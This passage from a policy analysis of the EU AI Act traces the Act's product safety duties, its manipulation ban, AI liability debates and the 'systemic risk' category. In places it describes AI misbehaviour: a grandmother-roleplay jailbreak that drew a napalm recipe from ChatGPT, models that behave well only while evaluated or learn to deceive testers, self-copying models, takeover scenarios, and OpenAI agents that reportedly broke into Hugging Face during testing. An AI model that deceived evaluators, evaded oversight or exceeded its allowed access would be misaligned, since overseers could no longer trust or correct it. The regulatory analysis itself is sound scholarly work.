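So two groups with very different fears wanted the law to place duties on the original developer before release, whatever the customer planned to do. People who weren't concerned about existential risk found the same gap in the Act as FLI and proposed to close it in much the same way. This is good evidence that the product safety argument was sound in its own right, and not a pretext for regulating AI for some other reason.

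A member of Parliament could vote for Article 28b without having a view on whether AI might kill everyone. This was a political advantage, because support did not depend on the most disputed claim. But if concern about privacy and bias was enough to justify the rules, their adoption does not show that legislators had accepted any claim about catastrophe, or that they would enforce the rules with catastrophe in mind.

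The two groups would also have wanted different things from the same article. Gebru and colleagues wanted evaluations for bias across many protected characteristics, adapted to local and national context, and insisted that the definition cover fairly mundane statistical models, such as those that help allocate welfare benefits. FLI's definition in 2022 was nearly as broad, so the difference did not yet matter much. But a welfare model can ruin thousands of lives without endangering humanity, so the difference would matter once legislators began to single out the most capable models.

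Neither group can take full credit for the outcome. France had changed the Council's text a year before the April brief, and Gebru and colleagues referred to reports that Parliament was already considering duties for the original developers. Boine and Rolnick write that academics and interest groups had been pointing out the problem since the Council's first debates, but they also give ChatGPT a large part in Parliament's decision. The advocates had already drafted text when ChatGPT's popularity made legislators want it.

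### Why product law fits these models badly

Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, agreed that the EU should regulate general-purpose models, but they objected to legislators adding them to a law designed for something else. The Commission had settled its approach in a White Paper of February 2020, when the public argument was largely about COMPAS, a program that estimated whether American defendants would reoffend. COMPAS was a statistical formula with a few inputs and one use, and the Commission drafted the Act on the assumption that AI was broadly similar.

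Boine and Rolnick argue that three mistaken beliefs followed: that danger depends only on where people use a system, that it affects individuals rather than society, and that it comes from bad data. They tested the last belief against eight harms from general-purpose AI, including libel, malware and weapons of mass destruction. Strict data rules might at best have prevented one of the eight, bias.

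In its recommendations for the trilogue, Microsoft (2023) still asked negotiators to "Acknowledge that risks are most often context and use-case specific" and to limit developers' duties to what they could reasonably address while designing the model. The argument is reasonable for the bank, because nobody can tell whether a model's lending decisions are fair without knowing who the applicants are and what the bank does with the output. It is much weaker for chemical weapons, because the model already contains the relevant knowledge, or doesn't, before any customer uses it.

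Article 28b no longer relied on intended purpose, but Boine and Rolnick found other problems with it. For instance, it required an appropriate level of predictability, which they thought was impossible to achieve. A developer can't test every input in every context, and nobody could yet trace in detail how a large neural network arrives at an output. They still did not want legislators to lower the requirement, and argued that companies should release such systems only "once they are proved to be safe". Taken literally, this would have kept every large language model of the time off the EU market, a more drastic outcome than the six-month pause in training that FLI had called for in March.

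Parliament's text also gave companies fifteen working days to correct a system that broke the rules, but a general-purpose model is harder to repair than a lift, where an engineer can replace the faulty part. Boine and Rolnick describe how a user got ChatGPT to give a recipe for napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to recite one at bedtime. In such cases, they write, OpenAI added code to block that particular prompt. The model still contained the recipe, and a different prompt could bring it out. They wanted developers to publish these patches so that outsiders could see which faults remained.

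They also worried that the law could reward less candid companies if providers assessed the risks of their own models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken of catastrophic or existential risk within years, while Meta rejected the idea, even though the three companies made similar products. A provider that reported grave risks would get its model to market later than one that reported few.

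This objection is stronger against FLI's 2022 articles and the Council's text than against Parliament's, because the first two still relied on the high-risk requirements and their intended purposes. A more basic problem with all three was that phrases such as "appropriate level" and "reasonably foreseeable" did not specify how safe a model had to be. In EU product law, technical standards usually specify this.

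### Standards and the delay

EU product laws set out requirements in general terms, and standards bodies write the details. For the AI Act, those bodies are mainly CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations in which industry has a leading role. Companies do not have to follow their standards, but a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it has met the matching legal requirement.

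Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, use EU specifications for HIV and Covid tests to show how precise such rules can be. The specifications set out how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether experts or laypeople carry them out, which results to record, and what score a test must reach. Nothing comparable existed for AI, and when the Commission's research centre examined eight promising AI standards, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail.

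General-purpose models made the task harder still. A safety engineer normally starts from an intended use, lists what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and severe each outcome is. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so the list has no obvious end. Engineers can take ordinary software apart and check each component, but Pouget and Zuhdi compare most machine learning systems to the human body, which doctors can only understand by examining and testing it. A model may also give very different answers to two nearly identical questions. The Act told developers to use "state of the art" methods to reduce risk, yet the safety policies that leading companies submitted to the UK's AI Safety Summit showed no agreement on what those methods were.

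Gebru and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. They thought there was no stable method for evaluating these models, and feared that writing a method into law would produce "a superficial checkbox exercise".

The usual method of rating risk also suits catastrophe poorly. On Pouget and Zuhdi's sample scale, the highest level of severity covers serious injury, permanent impairment and death, so one death and a million deaths would get the same rating. That hardly matters for surgical instruments, but it matters a great deal to someone who fears extinction. Standards bodies could add more levels, but somebody would then have to decide how small a chance of mass death is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC were already unwilling to set thresholds for discrimination, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority.

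A new standard takes about three years to write and often more than five to update. Providers of general-purpose models avoided some of this wait because the compromise of late 2023 let them show compliance through codes of practice instead. The high-risk rules had no such alternative, which is partly why the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed them.

Legislators were still interested in regulating AI. During the same negotiations, Parliament and the Council agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, as the Council of the EU (2026) reported in April. Such a ban can take effect without a technical standard.

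Because of the delay, the bank's high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 and the hospital's in August 2028, although the hospital's tool still has to satisfy the older law on medical devices. The studio still has no high-risk duties, and the developer's own duties already apply.

FLI got this result partly because legislators did not grant one of its requests. It had wanted general-purpose models to fall under the product safety system, with Article 15, a conformity assessment and a CE mark. If the legislators had agreed, they would probably have postponed the duties on those models too.

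## Consumer protection: the manipulation ban and liability

While the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was trying to bring general-purpose models into the Act, it also tried to widen Article 5(1)(a), which bans AI that manipulates people in ways that harm them or others. In the Commission's 2021 draft, the ban covered only systems that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm.

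"Subliminal" usually describes a sight or sound that people can't consciously perceive. Uuk pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) that an image would have to appear for less than 50 milliseconds to qualify. He gave the example of an AI system that uses sensor data on when a man last filled his water bottle to work out that he is thirsty, then shows him a Coca-Cola advert. The man may not know why the advert appeared just then, but he can see it, so the technique is not subliminal and the draft AI Act would have allowed it.

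Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, gave the example of a toy whose voice assistant talks a child into a dangerous act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021). Even the Commission's own example fitted the word "subliminal" badly, because a child can hear a toy talking. The draft's separate ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children would have been a better basis for stopping such a toy.

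Uuk recommended deleting "subliminal techniques", so that the article would apply to any manipulative technique. He also recommended adding societal harm to the list of harms, because damage to elections or the rule of law may hurt each person only slightly. To keep this addition narrow, he suggested either tying it to democracy, the rule of law and equality, or borrowing the definition of systemic risk from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

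Uuk's evidence came from social media, including Instagram's effect on teenage girls and Cambridge Analytica's targeting of voters. The word "existential" appears once in the paper, in his biography, as part of the name of an organisation he had worked for.

According to Uuk, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) also objected that the draft ignored economic and societal harm, and wanted the words "in order to" removed because they required proof of intent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted "subliminal" removed, and Google and Facebook complained that the term was unclear. The Center for Data Innovation's *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022) went further, questioning the need for the ban. It noted that EU law already banned subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, and cited research suggesting that subliminal stimuli can at best prompt people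 to do what they already intended, in which case the draft's ban would have stopped very little.

### How the wording changed

Brakel told Politico in late 2022 that limiting the ban to subliminal methods would create loopholes. NEWS.am reports that by then Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, was pushing for a broader ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban and extended it to harmful effects on groups.

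| | Commission, 2021 | FLI's request, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Any manipulative technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Aim or effect | The aim must be to distort behaviour | No recommendation | Either is enough |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Add societal harm | Any significant harm to a person or group |

FLI therefore got most of its first request and little of its second. It can't claim sole credit for the first, because consumer and privacy groups had asked for the same thing. The change from aim to effect matches BEUC's complaint. The Council had already made this change in its December 2022 position, though it kept the word "subliminal".

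According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs debated whether to drop "purposeful" from the manipulation ban, since intent can be hard to prove, but kept it because they did not want the ban to be too broad. The final article thus bans "purposefully" manipulative techniques but also applies where nobody meant to distort anyone's behaviour, and the Commission had to explain how both could be true.

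### What harm an authority must show

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* appeared two days after the manipulation ban began to apply in February 2025. They say the ban applies only if four conditions are all met: (1) a company places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; (2) the system uses one of the listed techniques; (3) the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made; and (4) that decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

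In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits exploits the weaknesses of certain users and gets them to exercise excessively, without rest or water. The ban applies if the company could reasonably expect some of them to follow this advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. An authority can act before anyone has a heart attack, and it does not have to prove that the company intended to cause one.

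The idea of distorting behaviour comes from the consumer law that forbids false closing-down sales. Authorities normally ask how an average person would react. But the legal scholar Cohen (2023) traces the danger of AI manipulation to its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in individual decision-making. The average-person test is little help in judging a message written for one user, so the guidelines let authorities consider particular individuals in such cases.

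Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, authorities consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Suicide and serious injury qualify, but bruises normally do not. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the overall threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding.

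The guidelines describe societal harm as something that may accompany harm to individuals, but the effects on individuals must still be significant in each case. A chatbot that nudged millions of voters towards one candidate might change an election without seriously harming any of them, and an authority would struggle to apply the ban. Uuk's second recommendation was meant to cover such cases.

### Deceiving the people who test a model

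Two passages in the guidelines come much closer to the fear of losing control of AI. The ban can apply to a system that manipulates or deceives people even if no human intended it to. A model may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn to deceive because deception improves its performance on its training task.

The other passage describes an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction expect this to be one of the main ways safety tests fail. In its guide to the ban, the European Commission calls such behaviour particularly dangerous because it "defies any external human oversight". The ban is best known for covering subliminal advertising, but the Commission says it may also apply here if significant harm is reasonably likely.

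The manipulation ban can be made to cover a model that deceives its tester. The tester would be the deceived person, approving the model would be the distorted decision, and the ban also covers harm to "another person". Proving a violation would be harder, because an authority would have to find deception that is by design hard to find, and then show that serious harm was reasonably likely to follow.

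Most routes to catastrophe involve no manipulation. A model that gives a terrorist the help he asks for with a pathogen deceives nobody, and a model that copies itself to another company's servers by exploiting a software flaw does not distort anyone's decision. The ban also applies only once a company has placed a system on the market or put it to use, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

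A company that breaks the manipulation ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission gives the size of these fines as a reason to interpret the AI Act's bans narrowly. The later Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its own right, so providers that signed the Code have to consider that risk even where the ban does not apply.

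### Who pays when AI causes harm

A fine can punish a company, but none of the money goes to the people it harmed. Brando Benifei, the other MEP who led Parliament's work on the Act, sees this as a serious gap. He argues that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation, especially when an AI system made the decision by itself (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

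Liability law governs compensation and works in two main ways. Suppose the hospital's diagnostic tool from the earlier example, which runs on a general-purpose model, misses a patient's tumour.

Under fault-based liability, a woman who claims an AI tool harmed her must prove that someone failed to take the care the law requires, that she suffered harm, and that the failure caused it. If the developer never tested the tool on women her age, she would have to discover this from documents that only the developer holds, and then show that proper testing would have changed the tool's answer. The rules also differ among the 27 member states.

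Under product liability, a person who sues has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. The manufacturer then has to pay even if it was careful. The EU has had such rules since 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes, and updated them in 2024.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made fault-based claims easier. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes its two main tools. First, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. Second, the directive would have created a "presumption of causality". For example, if a patient whose tumour was missed by an AI system showed that the developer had broken a relevant duty, the court could presume that the breach led to the missed tumour, unless the developer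 proved otherwise.

This was less than Parliament had wanted. In a 2020 resolution drafted by Axel Voss, it had called for operators of high-risk AI to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay whether or not they had been careless. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended that the directive also cover general-purpose AI, which included the models that worried FLI most, and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

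The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told the Financial Times that the aim was to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports that she denied the American government had played any part in the decision.

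Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that scrapping it would create "a Wild West approach to AI liability" that helped only the largest technology companies, while smaller European ones faced 27 national systems. Lagodinsky (2025), in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, agreed with the Commission about cutting red tape, but thought scrapping the directive would bring about what the Commission wanted to avoid. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025) also defended the rules, for the sake of victims' rights and legal certainty. A year earlier, the same think tank had published the article comparing fears of superintelligence to Skynet, so support for AI liability did not depend on fear of extinction.

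But Parliament was divided. In May 2025, its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and wanted Parliament to reject it. In a debate covered in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, a Liberal MEP said that, according to many of the people she had met, existing law covered every known case. This was a fair challenge to a proposal meant to help ordinary victims, since its supporters should have been able to identify some whom the law had failed. The argument is weak when applied to catastrophe, because nobody has yet brought a case about one.

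The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 fills part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted personal data. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The hospital's patient could therefore claim compensation without showing that the developer was careless.

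Only individuals can claim under this directive, so a company cannot use it when an AI agent damages its systems. A job applicant cannot claim either if her only loss is that software unfairly rejected her. Both would have to rely on other laws, mostly national ones. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it is of little use when a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

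### The phone charger

On 22 October 2026 Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg and spent much of the time on the withdrawn directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She said people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She also asked for a new liability act covering the testing and development of AI, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake".

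Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. She said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, and parts of it were not yet in force. Kokalari had led work on the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some of those parts. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules.

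Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council" and no agreement in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability.

Síkela's account explains why the proposal failed, but neither it nor Kokalari's reply answers Benifei's complaint. The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, and the product rules leave out businesses and models still in testing.

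The phone charger comparison works well in a debate, but it fits the revised directive better than van Sparrentak's own proposal. Someone injured at home by an AI product will soon have much the same claim as the owner of a faulty charger. The incidents behind the debate were more like a charger exploding in the manufacturer's laboratory and burning down the business next door, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during testing.

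Uuk had made this point to Jahangir a few days earlier. He said that several MEPs, including van Sparrentak, Benifei and Voss, saw gaps in the law, and that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies ran experiments that could cause harm. He did not mention extinction in this part of the interview, and did not need to, because a company had already been attacked.

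The centre-right was less united than Kokalari's reply suggested. In the same debate, Voss, a member of the same political group, included liability in his proposal for international AI inspections. The liberals returned to the subject in November, when their group, Renew Europe, held a seminar called *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) on gaps in the EU laws that protect children online.

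### Damage that no company can pay for

Liability is also supposed to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them, and it can choose precautions without waiting for the EU to write a technical standard. This incentive works only if the company would still exist after the accident and could afford the damages.

Suppose an AI developer has assets worth €100 billion and each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does €10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €10 billion a year. But the company cannot pay out more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only €100 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for €1 billion a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company ten times as much as it saved.

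In general, a company's expected payment for an accident is the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Once the damage exceeds the assets, a worse accident does not increase the payment. After human extinction, the company would pay nothing, because there would be no claimants or courts. Its owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but liability law does not strengthen that reason.

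Liability could still reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly. If a developer had to pay for every break-in by its agents during testing, it would probably build stronger barriers around them, and these might also contain a more dangerous model. This would help only if small accidents tend to come before large ones. If a model behaved well until it could take control, it would cause no small accidents, and the developer would face no lawsuits beforehand.

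Nuclear power raises the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a reactor meltdown to a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers', because either could do more harm than any industry could pay for. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. This makes victims more likely to get some money quickly, but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. They also note that nuclear operators are liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse of their models.

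Compulsory insurance would make developers pay some of the cost of an accident before it happened. An insurer would charge a careless developer more, and might refuse to cover it until it improved. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which insurers, courts and credit rating agencies increasingly judged nuclear operators by how well they managed risk, not just by whether they met the legal minimum. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, made a more modest case in Brussels. He accepted that the AI Liability Directive would probably have meant companies needed insurance, but according to Simmons &amp; Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* he thought this bearable, because 85% of products and services sold in the EU were already insured.

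Zenner's figure is reassuring about ordinary accidents, but insurers set prices from records of past losses, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. Insurers also have limited funds, so they would want to cap their payouts, and victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above the cap. If the insurer's main contribution is to inspect the developer before anything goes wrong, a public regulator could do the same job without having to price catastrophic risk.

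Van Sparrentak's proposal to extend liability to testing would cover accidents that happen before a product goes on sale. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a related liability framework after the Hugging Face break-in, for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kokalari objects to more regulation in general. A more specific concern is that companies might run fewer dangerous tests if they had to pay for accidents during them, and developers run these tests partly to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. Legislators could reduce this risk by making developers pay at least as much for harm after release if a reasonable test would have revealed the danger.

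## How "systemic risk" became the legal category

When the trilogue began in mid-2023, Parliament wanted the same basic duties for every foundation model, and the Council wanted a later Commission act for systems with high-risk uses. Neither had proposed a separate class for the most capable AI models. In December the negotiators agreed to create one and define it by "systemic risk". A company now has to assess the risk of losing control of a model only if the model is in this class.

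### The negotiations of autumn 2023

Spain, which held the Council's presidency and had to find a compromise, proposed a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The Decoder reported that Spain at one stage wanted a tier for models with more than 45 million users. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), agreement on tiers seemed close after a negotiating session on 24 October.

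France, Germany and Italy then opposed it. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. They wanted foundation models to follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first, because they argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, called their alternative "mandatory self-regulation". It noted that the French developer Mistral AI was complaining loudly about the burden of compliance.

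The three governments were defending the idea behind the Commission's original draft, that AI is dangerous only in particular uses. If they had won, the Act would have had no category for a model that is dangerous however its customers use it. Most accounts of losing control of AI begin with such a model.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied in an article that month. It argued that AI models are products, since companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them, and that few other products can tell people how to write malware or spread a pathogen. Opponents of regulation had compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop anyone from hitting people with it. FLI answered that gun rights advocates reason the same way, and that limits on making and distributing a technology can still save lives. FLI also objected to codes of conduct because the Commission had been unable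 to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the voluntary code on disinformation.

The Mozilla Foundation also supported the tiers, but its concern was that small companies might be unable to repair flaws in the models they built on. AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) called it reckless to let the Act fail over this issue, but was almost as critical of the Spanish proposal. It objected that size and technical performance don't measure a model's effect on society, that an ill-intentioned person can do a lot of harm with an average model, and that talk of future risks drew attention away from present ones.

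On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risks. Tech Policy Press judged that the compromise weakened the rules overall. MEPs wanted binding duties for these models on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, but on 27 November the Spanish presidency made clear that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, Agence Europe reported.

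The next day, the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a draft that went a little further. Under this Council of the EU note, providers of models with systemic risk had to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They could show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved. So the three governments would get their codes, and Parliament would get legal duties behind them. The final session opened on 6 December. The negotiators needed more than 22 hours to settle the rules on general-purpose AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

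France, Germany and Italy had asked that providers face no penalties, but the Commission can fine them. The outcome was close to what FLI had campaigned for. But FLI's influence is hard to separate from Parliament's, because MEPs had already voted in June for binding duties on foundation models.

### Who introduced the term

The public record does not show that the advocates introduced "systemic risk". Brakel and Uuk did use similar words in July, before Spain's drafts, when they proposed a recital warning that general-purpose systems could pose "significant systemic harms to society as a whole", with democracy and the rule of law as examples. But they applied the phrase to the whole category of general-purpose systems, not to an especially capable class within it.

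One advocate, Bas (2023), did ask for such a class but gave it a different name, proposing in *RCG Position Paper* stricter rules for "frontier models" with capabilities that could pose "severe risks to public safety". The paper came from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works to reduce the risks of advanced AI. FLI's November article doesn't use the word "systemic" either, even though the institutions were then arguing about that very class.

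EU institutions wrote the drafts that made "systemic risk" a legal criterion. Taylor Wessing dates one draft from the Spanish presidency, which included an assessment of systemic risks for the most powerful models, to 5 November. AlgorithmWatch quotes a Spanish definition of high-impact models as those "which can disseminate systemic risks along the value chain". Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, attributes the new category to the Commission and the Spanish presidency, although the Commission's proposal is not public.

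Kutterer also identifies the Digital Services Act as a likely source. That law places general duties on all platforms and heavier duties, including assessing systemic risks, on the largest. Platforms fall into the largest group once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, the same figure Spain had tried to use for AI models. Spain very likely took the number from that law.

The word "systemic" also appears in an industry statement from October 2023 that Hub France IA (2024) published, and World Commerce Review's *Adapting the EU AI Act to deal with generative AI* refers to "non-systemic foundation models" in its own two-tier proposal.

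Kutterer thinks that the vigorous debate about existential risk, along with the shortage of time, probably helped to produce the new category, but does not name anyone who carried the term from that debate into the text. The Act's use of training computation to identify the most capable models is better evidence that people worried about extreme harm influenced it. Kutterer traces this idea to AI governance researchers. One prominent paper of July 2023 suggested that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations might have dangerous capabilities. Bas wanted a threshold of 10^24, which only seven existing models exceeded. The negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 and chose 10^25.

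The term "systemic risk" was probably attractive because it gave negotiators a way out of the November dispute. Kutterer observes that systemic risks are by nature not restricted to one use. Negotiators could therefore regulate models and still call the Act risk-based, without having to agree that a model might escape human control. The high threshold also left out most developers. If Bas's count was right, at most seven models could have been above 10^25 that October.

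### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

The single-sentence definition of systemic risk begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced of these models. The law therefore looks for dangerous models among the most advanced ones and defines the danger as a risk specific to their advanced capabilities. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the result "somewhat tautological", and Kutterer makes the same criticism.

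A lot depends on the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings:

- The risk must be of a kind that only the most advanced models pose. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models. A model that gives a would-be weapon-maker far more help than its predecessors did would qualify.
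- The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too, such as writing text. Invented facts and large-scale discrimination would then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the law as written requires a significantly greater risk, partly because Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. They consider this a mistake, since an older model can also do great damage if enough institutions rely on it. For someone worried about extinction, however, the link to capabilities may be the part of the definition that fits best, because only a very capable model could take control of anything.

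The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider therefore has to consider foreseeable harm that has never happened.

Legislators could have left out the market condition. Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act has no such condition, though it has the same legal basis as the AI Act, Article 114. They worry that a narrow reading would count only commercial losses, and argue for treating fundamental rights as part of the legal structure of the market. The Council's draft of 28 November was more commercial than the final text. It defined systemic risk by its potential for serious harm to "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". It did not mention fundamental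 rights, and it listed risks to national security, which the final text replaced with public security.

Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use them. The phrase resembles the Spanish wording that AlgorithmWatch criticised. The phrase was missing from the definition of 28 November but returned in the final text.

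### Examples in Recital 110

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk and colleagues, quotes the opening examples in Recital 110. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The list is explicitly not exhaustive.

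The recital then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", easier access to weapons, stronger cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The words about control match a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU signed with the United States, China and others at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023. The phrase closest to what FLI feared thus seems to have entered EU law from a statement that governments made about five weeks before the deal.

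This passage is a recital, so it creates no duty, and it was easy to overlook. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a study of ways to reduce such risks, gave its participants a summary of the risks mentioned in the Act. The summary had four categories: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias. It did not give loss of control a category of its own.

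### Which models, and what their providers must do

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, autonomy, and number of users.

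The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Kutterer describes how to estimate the total by multiplying the computers' speed by the time they spent on training. If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the chips together do 4 × 10^18 a second and pass the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

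The provider can still argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. Kutterer compares this right to one that large technology companies have under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Hacker and colleagues support a similar interpretation of Article 51, in which high-impact capabilities are not enough by themselves to establish systemic risk. A very advanced model with nearly perfect safeguards might pose none.

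*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports that about twenty-five models were above the training-compute threshold by 2025. The threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly. Kutterer expected it to become less useful as smaller models, trained on more and better data, overtook larger ones. Carey adds that developers may use less computation to train a model and more when it answers questions. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

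Some dangerous models may fall outside the class because they are not general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a biological model that meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk. But the Act also requires "significant generality", and does not make clear whether a model trained on biological data instead of human language can have it. Excluding such models would leave a gap if the main worry is an engineered pathogen. Bas had warned in 2023 that narrow models, including ones for drug discovery, carried significant risks.

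*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties are in addition to those that apply to all general-purpose models.

These duties cover much of what the advocates had asked for, but Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain. Bas had wanted providers to reduce the remaining risk to a level "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The article does not require outside evaluators. The open-ended duty to reduce systemic risk also replaced Parliament's requirement that models be corrigible.

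### What the term means for banks and platforms

EU banking law has defined systemic risk since 2010 as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. Kaufman and Scott, in a much-cited definition, contrast the breakdown of an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". Carey quotes this definition, as do Hacker and colleagues.

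The AI Act's approach to systemic risk focuses on what a single model can do, whereas a banking regulator would also consider how banks depend on each other. Hacker and colleagues think this approach ignores decades of research on systemic risk. For example, if thousands of AI agents from several companies all reacted badly to the same event, the capabilities of any one model might not explain the damage.

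Bank regulators also have more evidence to work with. The 2008 financial crisis showed how losses spread, whereas Carey describes the systemic risks of general-purpose AI as speculative and diffuse. Many of these risks would arise from the way a model interacts with society, not from failures within a network of AI companies.

| | Banking law | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of risk | Links between financial institutions | The design, functioning and use of a large service | The capabilities of an advanced model |
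| How the law describes it | A definition | A list of four types | A definition, with examples in a recital |
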